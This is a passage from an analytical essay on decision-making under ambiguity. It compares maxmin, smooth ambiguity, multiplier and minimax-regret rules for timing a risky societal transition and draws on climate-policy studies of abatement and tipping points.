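New scenarios can make the best date for the transition earlier or later. In the central case, the planner waits 37 years. If she learns of a new danger, such as an unfamiliar kind of weapon, and it adds 0.001 to the hazard, she should wait only 33. If she instead learns of a new way for the transition itself to fail, and it raises the starting risk from 50 to 60 percent, she should wait 40. A team that imagines only AI disasters will therefore tend to recommend a later date, and a team that imagines only the other dangers will tend to recommend an earlier one, even if every scenario is sound.

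Vivid stories may also make people overestimate a danger. Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a dramatic scenario a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If both are anxious, one exaggerated scenario could push the estimated total risk high enough for a regulator to ban the technology, especially in the early rounds. Analysts who have worked through many scenarios may instead become overconfident and assume that little remains to be imagined.

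A planner can allow for unlisted catastrophes by adding a margin to the highest hazard and another to the highest starting risk. No data determine the size of either margin. Adding one without the other would bias the date chosen for the transition.

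## Can aversion to ambiguity be a matter of degree?

Under maxmin, a model inside the ambiguity set can determine the date by itself, while one just outside it counts for nothing. A planner may prefer to give an implausible model a small weight, and to dislike ambiguity without looking only at the worst case. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that allows both. The planner gives each model i a weight μᵢ, her probability that it is the right one. She computes the chance of success in each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages:

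S(T) = μ₁φ(V₁(T)) + μ₂φ(V₂(T)) + ...

If φ is a straight line, she chooses the same date as a Bayesian. If φ is concave, it flattens out as success becomes more likely, so raising the chance of success by a given amount counts for more in a model where success is unlikely than in one where it is already likely. She then dislikes differences in the chance of success between models, much as a risk-averse person dislikes swings in wealth.

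The weights describe the planner's beliefs, and φ describes her attitude to ambiguity. The 2003 working version of *A Smooth Model* gives the example of someone who guesses that a certain expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed. She thinks this guess is less solid than a known 20 percent chance in a lottery, so she is more cautious when she relies on it. Klibanoff and colleagues object that maxmin doesn't separate beliefs from attitude, because a larger set of priors can reflect poorer information, stronger aversion to ambiguity, or both. With the smooth model, an analyst can keep the weights fixed and compare the choices of two planners who have the same beliefs but differ in their aversion to ambiguity.

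### The four test worlds again

A common choice for φ is a power function:

φ(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

At γ = 1 the function becomes ln(x). γ is the planner's relative ambiguity aversion. For example, suppose she thinks Ellsberg's unknown urn is equally likely to contain 40 or 60 black balls out of 100. At γ = 0 she values a bet on black as much as a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning, and at γ = 10 as much as one with a known 43 percent chance.

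When she considers waiting slightly longer, she weights the change in each world's chance of success in proportion to μᵢVᵢ^(−γ). The table gives these effective weights as percentages, starting from equal weights on the four test worlds.

| γ | Best date (years from now) | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 27 | 13 | 41 | 19 |
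| 5 | 24.3 | 22 | 4 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 11 | 0 | 87 | 2 |
| 20 | 21.1 | 2 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| no limit | 20.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The date first rises because aversion increases the weight of World 1 relative to World 4, since success is less likely in World 1 (0.65 against 0.81). After 20 years, a further year of waiting helps in World 1 about as much as it hurts in World 4, so this shift in weight makes the planner wait longer. World 3 gains even more weight, but at first this matters little because a further year there lowers the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Once γ passes about 6, World 3 has enough weight for these small losses to outweigh the gains in World 1. The date then falls back towards 20 years, which is the best date for World 3 and also the maxmin date, since the smooth model approaches maxmin as aversion grows without limit.

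The delay therefore does not necessarily keep increasing as the planner becomes more averse to ambiguity. The next table, which again uses equal weights, shows that the effect depends on which models the planner considers.

| Models considered | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four test worlds | 20 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Worlds 1 and 4 only | 18 | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| Hazard of 0.001 or 0.01, with k = 0.063 | 31 | 25 | 22 | 21 |

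In the second row, World 1 has the lower chance of success for any wait up to 33 years, so aversion lengthens the wait up to the point where the two worlds are equally good. In the third row, the high-hazard model is always worse, and an early crossing is better under that model.

Mazzon and Tankov (2024), in *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning*, find a similar effect for the owner of a coal-fired power plant who doesn't know which climate policies will follow. A more ambiguity-averse owner tends to close the plant earlier because she gives more weight to the scenario with the highest carbon price, where it should close at once. Mazzon and Tankov prefer the smooth model to maxmin for such investments because an investor who looks only at the worst case may miss good opportunities.

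Under the power function, a far-fetched model can still determine the planner's choice. Suppose she gives a weight of one in a billion to a world where the hazard is 0.01, a transition today would certainly fail, and safety progress is only 0.0001. At γ = 10 she waits about 100 years, as a maxmin planner would, because her φ falls so steeply near zero. If progress in that world were zero, every date would again be equally bad for any γ of 1 or more.

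### Penalising models instead of excluding them

In their *multiplier preferences* of 2001, Hansen and Sargent put a price on departing from a reference model. Applied to the test worlds, the planner starts with reference weights μ but doesn't fully trust them. She considers every alternative set of weights w and judges a date by:

M(T) = min over w of [w₁V₁(T) + w₂V₂(T) + ... + θR(w, μ)]

R is again relative entropy, here measuring how far the weights w are from her reference weights μ. The penalty parameter θ measures how much she trusts μ. If θ is infinite, the penalty rules out any departure from μ and she is a Bayesian. As θ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and her choices approach those of maxmin.

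The weights that minimise the expression have a simple form:

wᵢ is proportional to μᵢ exp(−Vᵢ(T)/θ)

This is called exponential tilting. If the chance of success is lower by θ in one world than in another, the relative weight of the world with the lower chance rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At θ = 0.1, that is a difference of ten percentage points. These weights aren't her beliefs. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a decision maker who deliberately tilts the probabilities against himself to make his choice robust.

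Substituting the tilted weights into the formula gives:

M(T) = −θ ln(μ₁ exp(−V₁(T)/θ) + μ₂ exp(−V₂(T)/θ) + ...)

This ranks dates exactly as the smooth model does when φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ). With equal reference weights on the test worlds, the best wait rises from 20 years at an infinite θ to 25 at θ = 0.1, then falls to 23 at θ = 0.05 and back to 20 at θ = 0.02. At θ = 0.1, World 3 has 73 percent of the tilted weight and World 1 has 19 percent. Because a chance of success is between zero and one, tilting at this θ can raise one world's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most about 22,000. The almost hopeless world with a weight of one in a billion therefore has practically no effect on the date.

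Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, place both this rule and maxmin in a larger family. A decision maker with *variational preferences* values an option f at:

min over P of [E_P[u(f)] + c(P)]

Here c(P) is the penalty for considering the probability distribution P. If c(P) is θ times relative entropy, the result is multiplier preferences. If it is zero for every distribution in a set and infinite for all others, the result is maxmin. A planner could also choose a penalty function between these, with small penalties for moderate doubts and large ones for extreme doubts, but she would have to justify its shape.

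She also has to decide what she distrusts. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about the prior, meaning the weights on the models, from doubt about whether each model is correct. They began with doubt about the models, but in their framework the axioms that others later gave for multiplier and variational preferences express doubt about the prior.

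This distinction affects when a planner makes the transition. At θ = 0.1, she waits 25 years if she distrusts her weights on the test worlds. If she trusts the weights but distrusts the chance of success that each world implies, she waits about 21 years when she applies the penalty separately within each world. If she applies it only to her overall probability of success, she waits 20 years, as a Bayesian would, because the penalised value is highest when that probability is highest.

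### The dispute over the smooth model

The smooth model requires the planner to put exact weights on the models, but she may have wanted a new rule because she couldn't supply them. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, turns this problem into a thought experiment with two urns. The first urn holds one red ball and two others, each blue or green. A draw from the second urn determines the colours of those two. The second urn holds one ball labelled r and two others labelled b or g in unknown numbers. If r is drawn, the first urn's other two balls are one blue and one green. If b is drawn, both are blue, and if g is drawn, both are green.

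Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices when betting on the colour should also make them when betting on the label. Epstein thinks her aversion to ambiguity should if anything be stronger for labels, since she knows nothing about how many are b and how many are g. But the smooth model treats the labels as the possible models and gives them exact weights, so it predicts no ambiguity aversion in bets on the label. Similarly, a planner who uses the smooth model must be willing to bet on which test world is real as though she knew the odds.

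Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's description of the problem leaves out part of what the person knows. They give the second urn six balls, two of them labelled r, and treat each of its five possible compositions as a model. A concave φ then produces Ellsberg's choices for both urns, and the aversion is stronger for labels. In the timing decision, the planner would also treat the weights on the test worlds as unknown and assign weights to the possible weightings.

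Epstein anticipated this reply and objected that if a modeller can always enlarge the description, no behaviour could refute the assumption of exact weights. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the description should include all the relevant information the person has, so it is fixed before anyone sees her choices. They add that experiments with two physical urns can test the assumption. This seems to remove the contradiction, but it doesn't help a planner who has no basis for weighting the test worlds, because she is unlikely to have a better basis for assigning weights to the possible weightings.

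In Epstein's other experiment, different people independently fill two urns, each with 50 balls that may be red or blue. You can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or let a fair coin choose between the two bets. Epstein thinks an ambiguity-averse person could reasonably see no advantage in the coin, because neither bet hedges the other. The coin also has no advantage under maxmin, since both urns could be unfavourable. With a strictly concave φ, the coin is better than either bet. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this as ordinary diversification, because the coin halves the person's exposure to each unknown. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, who also helped develop the model, which found evidence that ambiguity-averse people prefer the coin.

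Denti and Pomatto (2022) later derived the smooth model in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* from preferences over ordinary options, without separate bets on which probability model is right. They study a special case in which the decision maker believes data could eventually reveal the true probability model. The background hazard fits this case badly, because a society can't learn it reliably from its own history.

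### Can anyone measure the aversion?

If φ describes a person's attitude and stays the same from one decision to another, an analyst could measure it using bets on urns and then apply it to larger questions. Several studies of financial markets do this. Epstein sees no justification for this approach because, in his version of the two-urn problem, a change in what the person knows about the urn appears as a change in φ. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that in their fuller description only the weights change, so φ can still be measured in principle.

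Even so, the result depends on beliefs that the analyst can't see. Suppose someone values a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn as much as a bet with a known 45 percent chance of winning. Her γ is about 5.7 if she thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 40 or 60 black balls, but about 0.75 if she thinks it is equally likely to contain 25 or 75. In the test worlds, the wait is 24 years with the first value and 21 years with the second.

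Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proposes a similar way to measure θ. An experimenter finds the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as a bet on the known urn, then does the same for the unknown urn. The larger the gap between the two amounts, the lower her θ. For the person in the example, θ is about 2.5 if winning has a utility of one and losing zero. That value would lengthen the best wait in the test worlds by less than half a year.

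To distinguish aversion to ambiguity from aversion to risk, the experimenter needs bets with known odds. Strzalecki shows that when every bet has unknown odds, a risk-averse person who fully trusts her probabilities can make exactly the same choices as a risk-neutral person who distrusts hers.

### Should a society share the attitude?

Even a reliable measurement of people's aversion to ambiguity wouldn't settle how a society should choose. Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for violating Savage's axiom "debatable" as a standard of rationality, though they think many people would defend the violation after reflection. A government could respect its citizens' aversion to ambiguity, as it might respect their aversion to risk. But citizens differ, and their attitude to small bets may be a poor guide to a decision that could kill everyone, including people who don't share that attitude. Growiec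 and Prettner gave a similar warning about using individual estimates of risk aversion.

One could instead defend a concave φ as a response to weak evidence about the weights. A society should then become less averse to ambiguity as its evidence improves, but in the smooth model φ is a fixed taste. A planner who defends φ this way would have to lower γ herself as she learns more, and the model has no rule for how much.

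In the test worlds, the choice of γ matters less than the choice of weights. With equal weights, the best wait stays between 20 and 24 years whatever γ is, and choosing 24 years over 20 lowers the average chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points. Moving 70 percent of the weight to World 1 changes the Bayesian wait to about 75 years, and moving it to World 4 changes the wait to about 13 years.

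## What has climate economics learned from using these rules?

Climate change is the most developed application of these rules to long-term policy. A government has to decide how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which economists call abatement, before it knows how much harm the emissions will do. Cutting early costs money, but cutting late may push the climate past a tipping point, a threshold beyond which some large change is irreversible. The probabilities are also disputed because climate scientists' models give different estimates.

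Much of the dispute concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013) plots estimates from a range of published studies. Each estimate is a probability distribution, and many conflict. Scientists have no agreed way to pick the best one or to combine them. The estimates aren't independent, and they already draw on the historical temperature record, so that record can't also be used to test them. Anyone who averages the distributions has to choose the weights subjectively.

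Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions matters a great deal for policy. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) runs a range of plausible climate responses through DICE, a widely used model that links economic growth, emissions and warming. It estimates the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In a scenario where warming temporarily exceeds 1.5 degrees, climate uncertainty alone makes the top of the plausible range for this cost about five times the bottom.

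### Why the shape of the damages matters

Millner and colleagues use the smooth model, which weights each distribution and penalises policies whose expected welfare varies across distributions. They take several abatement paths as given and use DICE to measure how much better each is than business as usual. Their results therefore show how much the penalty raises the value of abatement, but not how much more abatement would be best.

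For these paths, more ambiguity aversion makes abatement more valuable, but the size of the effect depends on the damage function, which gives the economic loss at each temperature. The effect is small if damages stay fairly flat at high temperatures, but if they rise steeply, welfare is as sensitive to ambiguity aversion as it is to one of the field's most studied parameters, which controls both risk aversion and the smoothing of consumption over time.

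For example, suppose one distribution implies 3 degrees of warming and another implies 6. A standard version of DICE sets the loss at 0.267 percent of GDP times the square of the warming, which gives losses of 2.4 and 9.6 percent. If the loss instead rose with the fifth power of the warming and was still 2.4 percent at 3 degrees, it would be 77 percent at 6. Not knowing which distribution is right is a modest problem under the squared formula, but under the fifth-power formula it could be the most important consideration in choosing a policy.

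*Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) also finds that the choice of attitude to uncertainty matters a great deal, as much as the choice of discount factor, which economists have argued about for much longer. It ranks limits on total carbon emissions under several decision criteria, using evidence that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had assembled.

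Theory alone doesn't determine whether ambiguity aversion should lead to more or less abatement. *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), an earlier version of Millner and colleagues' paper, warns that the direction may depend on the details of the model.

### When abatement brings the experts closer together

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, find that the most important detail is how expert disagreement changes with abatement. In their model, a planner pays for abatement today to lower the probability of a later catastrophe, and experts disagree about how that probability depends on abatement. They measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities. An ambiguity-averse planner has an extra reason to abate if disagreement shrinks as abatement rises, and a reason to abate less if it grows.

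Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent without abatement and 5 percent with strong abatement, while a pessimist puts it at 50 percent without and 10 percent with. A planner who weights them equally expects abatement to lower the chance by 22.5 percentage points. If she gives the pessimist three quarters of the weight, she expects a reduction of about 31 points, so she abates more. Now suppose both put the chance at 30 percent without abatement, but the optimist thinks abatement would lower it to 5 percent and the pessimist only to 25. The same shift in weight cuts the expected reduction from 15 points to 10, so she abates less, because this pessimist doubts that abatement works.

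Berger and colleagues then use interviews with 12 climate scientists about the collapse of a major Atlantic current that carries heat northwards. For 2 degrees of warming between 2000 and 2100, four put the chance of collapse at 5 percent or more. For 4 degrees, three put it at 40 percent or more. For 6 degrees, two put it at 90 percent, while others still thought collapse very unlikely. The experts therefore disagree less if the world warms less, which is the condition for more abatement. Part of this agreement comes from the curves that Berger and colleagues fit to the answers, which all assign zero probability of collapse at zero warming.

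Finally, they add the catastrophe to DICE as a permanent loss of 20 percent of GDP, a figure they call rather speculative. The parameter ρ measures the planner's aversion to risk, and μ measures her aversion to uncertainty about which expert is right. She is ambiguity averse only if μ is larger than ρ.

| ρ | μ | Cut in emissions, 2010–2100, relative to standard DICE | Social cost of carbon in 2015 (per tonne) | Warming by 2100 |
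|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE, no catastrophe | – | – | $17.7 | 3.1°C |
| 0 | 0 | 13% | $20.4 | 2.9°C |
| 1 | 1 | 15% | $20.8 | 2.9°C |
| 1 | 10 | 19% | $21.5 | 2.8°C |
| 10 | 10 | 42% | $27.0 | 2.5°C |

Berger and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty raises abatement significantly, but their table supports a more modest claim. The planner who makes the largest cut, 42 percent, treats risk and model uncertainty alike, so she isn't ambiguity averse. Ambiguity aversion, which the third and fourth rows isolate, adds less than four percentage points, while just allowing that the catastrophe is possible adds 13.

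The effect again depends on how much the catastrophe would cost. With ρ at 4, raising μ from 0 to 10 lowers cumulative emissions by about 8 percent. The reduction is about 1 percent if the catastrophe costs 10 percent of GDP and about 20 percent if it costs 30 percent.

They also test a separate effect, ambiguity prudence, a willingness to save more for the future because it is ambiguous. To isolate it, they invent experts who disagree equally at every temperature. Ambiguity prudence then makes a visible difference only when the planner is extremely averse to model uncertainty. The pattern of disagreement between the experts matters much more than the planner's ambiguity prudence.

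### Ambiguous tipping points

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, study a planner who doesn't know the temperature at which the climate will tip and can't give the possible thresholds precise probabilities. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping, apart from any effect of ambiguity aversion, raises the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent and lowers peak warming by up to half a degree. Ambiguity aversion raises the tax further in their numerical model, but they show that in general it could lower the tax instead.

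*Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) traces this to two channels. A policy changes the probability of tipping, and its benefits may also differ before and after the climate has tipped. A planner who fears that the threshold is near will abate more if she thinks she can still avoid crossing it. If she thinks the climate will probably tip whatever she does, she cares more about how useful abatement would be afterwards.

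*Tipping points and ambiguity in IAMs*, another version of their work, compares the two sources of caution and finds that the possibility of a tipping point matters more for the social cost of carbon than ambiguity about where the threshold is. In both this study and Berger and colleagues' study, leaving the catastrophe out of the model is a larger mistake than choosing the wrong attitude to ambiguity.

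### Uncertainties that multiply and uncertainties that cancel

Most of these studies make one part of the problem ambiguous, but *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2020) treats uncertainty about the climate and about the economy together. It uses tools from finance to value the future harm from a tonne of carbon somewhat as an investor values a stream of uncertain payments. Doubts about the models then change the probabilities the planner applies to future outcomes, as the multiplier rule does when it shifts weight towards models that predict bad outcomes.

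*Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports that uncertainty about warming and uncertainty about damage multiply, and together raise the social cost of carbon substantially. For example, if one more tonne of emissions might cause twice as much warming as expected, and each degree might do twice as much damage, the harm could be four times as large. A study that varied only one of the two would find at most a doubling.

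The uncertainties don't always reinforce each other. A press release from the research news service AlphaGalileo, *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, describes a study that treats three quantities as ambiguous in turn. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.5 percent relative to business as usual, at a cost of 0.8 percent of output.

| What is ambiguous | Best cut in emissions |
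|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% |
| Economic damage | 54.1% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.8% |

A planner who is averse to ambiguity favors more abatement when the harm from emissions is uncertain and less when the cost of abatement is uncertain. When both are uncertain, the effects offset each other. According to the press release, this could help explain why people disagree about carbon policy.

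Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, add learning. Their planner revises her beliefs about climate sensitivity as evidence arrives, and expects to do so. If her aversion to ambiguity falls as she becomes better off, the ambiguity generally makes her willing to invest more today. But the same amount of uncertainty about the climate can produce different amounts of uncertainty about welfare, which can change the size of the effect or even reverse it.

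Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024) find in *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?* that uncertainty about technological innovation matters more than uncertainty about the climate or the damages. Their cautious planner cuts emissions immediately and invests heavily in research. Uncertainty about innovation is the closest analogue in these studies to uncertainty about safety progress.

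### A regret-based study from 2026

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combine published assumptions about population and growth, the climate, abatement costs and damages into 100 models. They find the best policy for each model, then test all 100 policies in every model. A policy's regret in a model is how far it falls short of the best policy for that model. They choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so they don't need to put weights on the models.

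The chosen policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, earlier than about 80 percent of the candidate policies. Its peak warming averages 2.2 degrees and does not exceed 2.6 degrees in any model. Across all the policies, peak warming reaches as much as 5 degrees. A policy that maximises expected welfare with equal weights on the models reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the chosen policy.

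The main reason is that emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting 500 billion tonnes too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the ratio is about fifteen for the worst cases. The most severe regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, because the losses then accumulate.

Regret aversion may not explain the whole 30-year difference, though. Rennels and colleagues also choose the policy with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. Average regret is the average welfare of the best policies minus the average welfare of the chosen policy. If regret is in the same units as welfare, minimising its average should select the same policy as maximising average welfare with equal weights. But the equal-weight policy wasn't one of the 100 candidates.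 The difference must therefore come at least partly from the limited list of candidates or from the way the study measures regret.

### Closing a power plant while learning

The studies discussed so far all concern how much to abate. Mazzon and Tankov ask when to take a single irreversible step, which makes their problem more like a transition. In their model, the owner of a coal-fired power plant can run it for up to 30 years. Its profits depend on fuel, electricity and carbon prices, which in turn depend on which climate scenario the world is following. She can close the plant at any time and recover 30 percent of what it cost.

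Each year she sees a noisy signal, such as national emissions. If emissions fall steadily, she raises the probability of an orderly move away from fossil fuels and lowers that of a late one. Mazzon and Tankov apply the smooth model to allow for ambiguity about the initial probabilities. They prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to an ordinary stopping problem with different initial probabilities. The analyst finds the unfavourable set of scenario probabilities, with a penalty for departing from the original ones, and then solves the ordinary problem under that set.

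Suppose the true scenario is that governments impose very high carbon prices without coordinating. An owner who knew this would close the plant at once. If she doesn't know it but accepts the initial probabilities, she closes between the second and the eighth year, because the evidence takes time to accumulate. Ordinary uncertainty about the scenario causes most of the loss in the plant's value, and ambiguity aversion, which leads her to close earlier, reduces the value by a further 10 to 20 percent.

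Mazzon and Tankov find the same pattern for an investor who must decide when to sell a share whose price might grow by −5, 5 or 15 percent a year. A falling price is evidence of slow growth, so she sells once it has fallen far enough, and a more ambiguity-averse investor sells after a smaller fall.

Without the 30 percent refund, the plant would have a negative value in the worst scenario, which the paper's version of the smooth model can't handle. The refund also makes closure the safe option. The owner knows what she will receive if she closes, so ambiguity affects only the value of continuing and makes her close sooner, as it does for the worker with a job offer. A society has no such guarantee when it makes a risky transition. While it waits, it could also learn about safety progress from measurements, though not much about the background hazard.

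### From abatement to delay

Berger and colleagues suggest that other fields, including the study of technological change, could use their measure of disagreement. To apply it to a transition, we can replace climate damages with the transition risk, abatement with delay, and the chance of reaching a tipping point with the background hazard.

The last pair is a poor match. Abatement lowers both the damages and the chance of tipping, so fear of either is a reason to abate more. Delay lowers the transition risk but prolongs exposure to the background hazard. Caution in climate policy usually costs a small part of output, while delaying a transition also risks losing everything.

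Even so, the test itself carries over. For a planner with a mild aversion to ambiguity, the value of a date under the multiplier rule is approximately:

M(T) ≈ average of V(T) − (variance of V(T))/(2θ)

The average and the variance are over the models, and a lower θ means more aversion. The planner should wait longer than a Bayesian would if the variance is falling at the Bayesian's chosen date, and go sooner if it is rising.

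The next table applies this to one unknown at a time. Each unknown has a low and a high value with equal weights, while the other quantities stay at their central values. The middle columns give the gap between the two success probabilities, in percentage points. The last two columns compare a Bayesian planner with one who uses the smooth model with γ = 5.

| What is ambiguous | Gap today | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 80 years | Bayesian wait (years) | Wait at γ = 5 (years) |
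|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk, 0.1 or 0.9 | 80 | 41 | 21 | 6 | 0 | 37 | 39 |
| Hazard, 0.001 or 0.01 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 28 | 47 | 31 | 25 |
| Safety progress, 0.02 or 0.2 | 0 | 33 | 31 | 20 | 8 | 32 | 50 |

The starting risk behaves like climate sensitivity. Delay narrows the disagreement about it, so ambiguity aversion favors more caution about the transition. The hazard behaves like the cost of abatement, because delay widens the disagreement about it and aversion favors going sooner. Disagreement about safety progress widens for the first 12 years and then narrows. It is already narrowing by the time a Bayesian would make the transition, so aversion lengthens the wait.

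The test also shows why large disagreements can have small effects. The two estimates of the starting risk are as far apart as any in the table, but aversion adds only two years to the wait because safety work has narrowed the gap to about 7 points by year 37. The effect of aversion depends on how much the models disagree at the date in question and how fast that disagreement is changing. Berger and colleagues' climate experts still disagree strongly at the levels of warming that DICE recommends, so aversion can still have an effect there.

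With the four test worlds combined, the disagreement is falling slightly at the Bayesian date of 20 years and keeps falling until about year 30. This agrees with the earlier finding that ambiguity aversion lengthens the wait in this combined case by at most about four years. The effects of the hazard and of safety progress mostly cancel, much as ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about abatement cost offset each other in the AlphaGalileo study.

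### Conclusions that depend on the climate

Berger and colleagues write that deep uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and nearly all of the climate studies support that. But the conclusion depends on experts agreeing that the danger is low at one end of the scale, where there is little or no further warming. The timing problem has no such end, and neither of its extremes counts as inaction. Crossing today exposes society to the full starting risk, and waiting forever ends in a catastrophe in any world with a positive hazard.

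The claim that uncertainties multiply also applies only partly to the timing of a risky transition. For a maxmin planner in the central case, pessimism about both the hazard and safety progress lowers the guaranteed chance of success more than pessimism about either alone, but the two have opposite effects on how long the planner waits. A higher social cost of carbon is always a reason for more abatement, whereas a lower chance of success isn't by itself a reason to cross earlier or later.

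The lesson about investing in research carries over better. Barnett and colleagues' planner invests in research as well as abatement, and a society facing a risky transition can likewise invest in safety research while it waits. If it could double the rate of safety progress in the central case, from 0.063 to 0.126, the best wait would fall from 37 years to 24 and the chance of success would rise from 0.85 to 0.90. Faster progress helps whether the planner mainly fears the transition or the years before it.

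In the timing problem, the asymmetry that Rennels and colleagues found can go in either direction. In World 4, where the hazard is high and safety progress is fast, the best wait is 12 years. Crossing ten years too early lowers the chance of success by 21 percentage points, while crossing ten years too late lowers it by only 5, so when mistakes are small it is safer to err toward patience, as it is for the climate. When mistakes are large, waiting too long can be worse than crossing too early. A planner who waits 118 years because she believes in World 1 loses 54 points if World 4 is real, while one who crosses after 12 years because she believes in World 4 loses 25 points if World 1 is real.

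## Which date would be least regretted, and does that depend on the options listed?

The 54 points that a planner loses by wrongly believing in World 1, and the 25 she loses by wrongly believing in World 4, are examples of *regret*, which Rennels and colleagues used to compare climate policies. For a date in a given world, it is the gap between the best chance of success that any available date offers there and the chance that this date offers:

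Rᵢ(T) = (highest Vᵢ among the available dates) − Vᵢ(T)

Minimax regret chooses the date whose largest regret, over all the worlds, is smallest.

Economists trace the rule to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage calls the quantity "loss" because "regret" suggests an emotion and implies that people eventually learn what they missed. His concern applies to a risky transition, since a failure might leave no one alive to feel regret.

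Savage thought maxmin was useless for statistics, and he gave the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it costs 1 in any case. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maxmin he throws the ladder away, even if he can test it for free, because any plan that relies on the test could do worse than a loss of 1. Under minimax regret, replacing a sound ladder also counts as a mistake, with a regret of 2, compared with 9 for using a defective one. If the test is right 95 percent of the time, following it has an expected regret of at most 0.45, so he follows it.

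### The four test worlds

The table gives the regret of several dates in each test world, with every delay available.

| Date (years from now) | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 20 (maxmin) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 33 (minimax regret) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
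| 118 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The least regretted date is about 33 years from now. That is much too early for World 1 and much too late for World 4. The regret is equal in both worlds, so moving the date either way would increase it in one of them.

A maxmin planner chooses 20 years because of World 3, the worst world, although the date makes little difference there. Waiting 33 years instead lowers her guaranteed chance of success only from 0.54 to 0.53 but reduces her largest regret by a third. This seems a good trade unless she has a special reason to think she is in World 3.

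Minimax regret doesn't generally favor longer delays than the other rules. In the next table, one quantity at a time is ambiguous, with a low and a high value, and the others stay at their central values. When no quantity is ambiguous, the best wait is 37 years.

| What is ambiguous | Maxmin wait (years) | Equal-weight Bayesian wait (years) | Minimax-regret wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, 0.001 or 0.01 | 21 | 31 | 32 |
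| Safety progress, 0.02 or 0.2 | 65 | 32 | 34 |
| Starting risk, 0.1 or 0.9 | 46 | 37 | 32 |

A maxmin planner acts as though the worst value were true, so her wait ranges from 21 to 65 years. A planner who minimises regret also considers what she would lose by being too pessimistic, so her date stays between the best dates for the two values. Her largest regret is only about 0.03 in each row.

### Removing options that nobody would choose

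The least regretted date depends on the options listed, because regret compares each date with the best one available. Suppose the law forbids any delay of more than 40 years. The least regretted date then moves from 33 to about 25 years, even though the planner wasn't going to wait more than 40 years anyway. The best she can do in World 1 is now a 40-year wait, with a success probability of 0.74 instead of 0.85. Crossing early therefore causes less regret in World 1, while the regret in World 4 is unchanged.

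| Longest delay allowed (years) | Least regretted date (years from now) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 33 | 0.13 |
| 80 | 32 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.02 |

A maxmin planner and an equal-weight Bayesian would both wait about 20 years in every row. Removing short delays, so that the planner can't cross within the first 25 years, makes the least regretted date later, moving it from 33 years to 40.

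Adding an option can also change the date. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is cheapest in one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice once someone adds a new option with suitable costs. For example, a crash programme might be certain to succeed in World 1 and certain to fail in the others. The planner would never choose it, since its regret in World 2 is 0.97. But listing it raises the best available chance of success in World 1, which moves her date from 33 years to 48. It can't move the date to 118 years, because a chance of success can't exceed 1, whereas the general proof has no such limit on costs.

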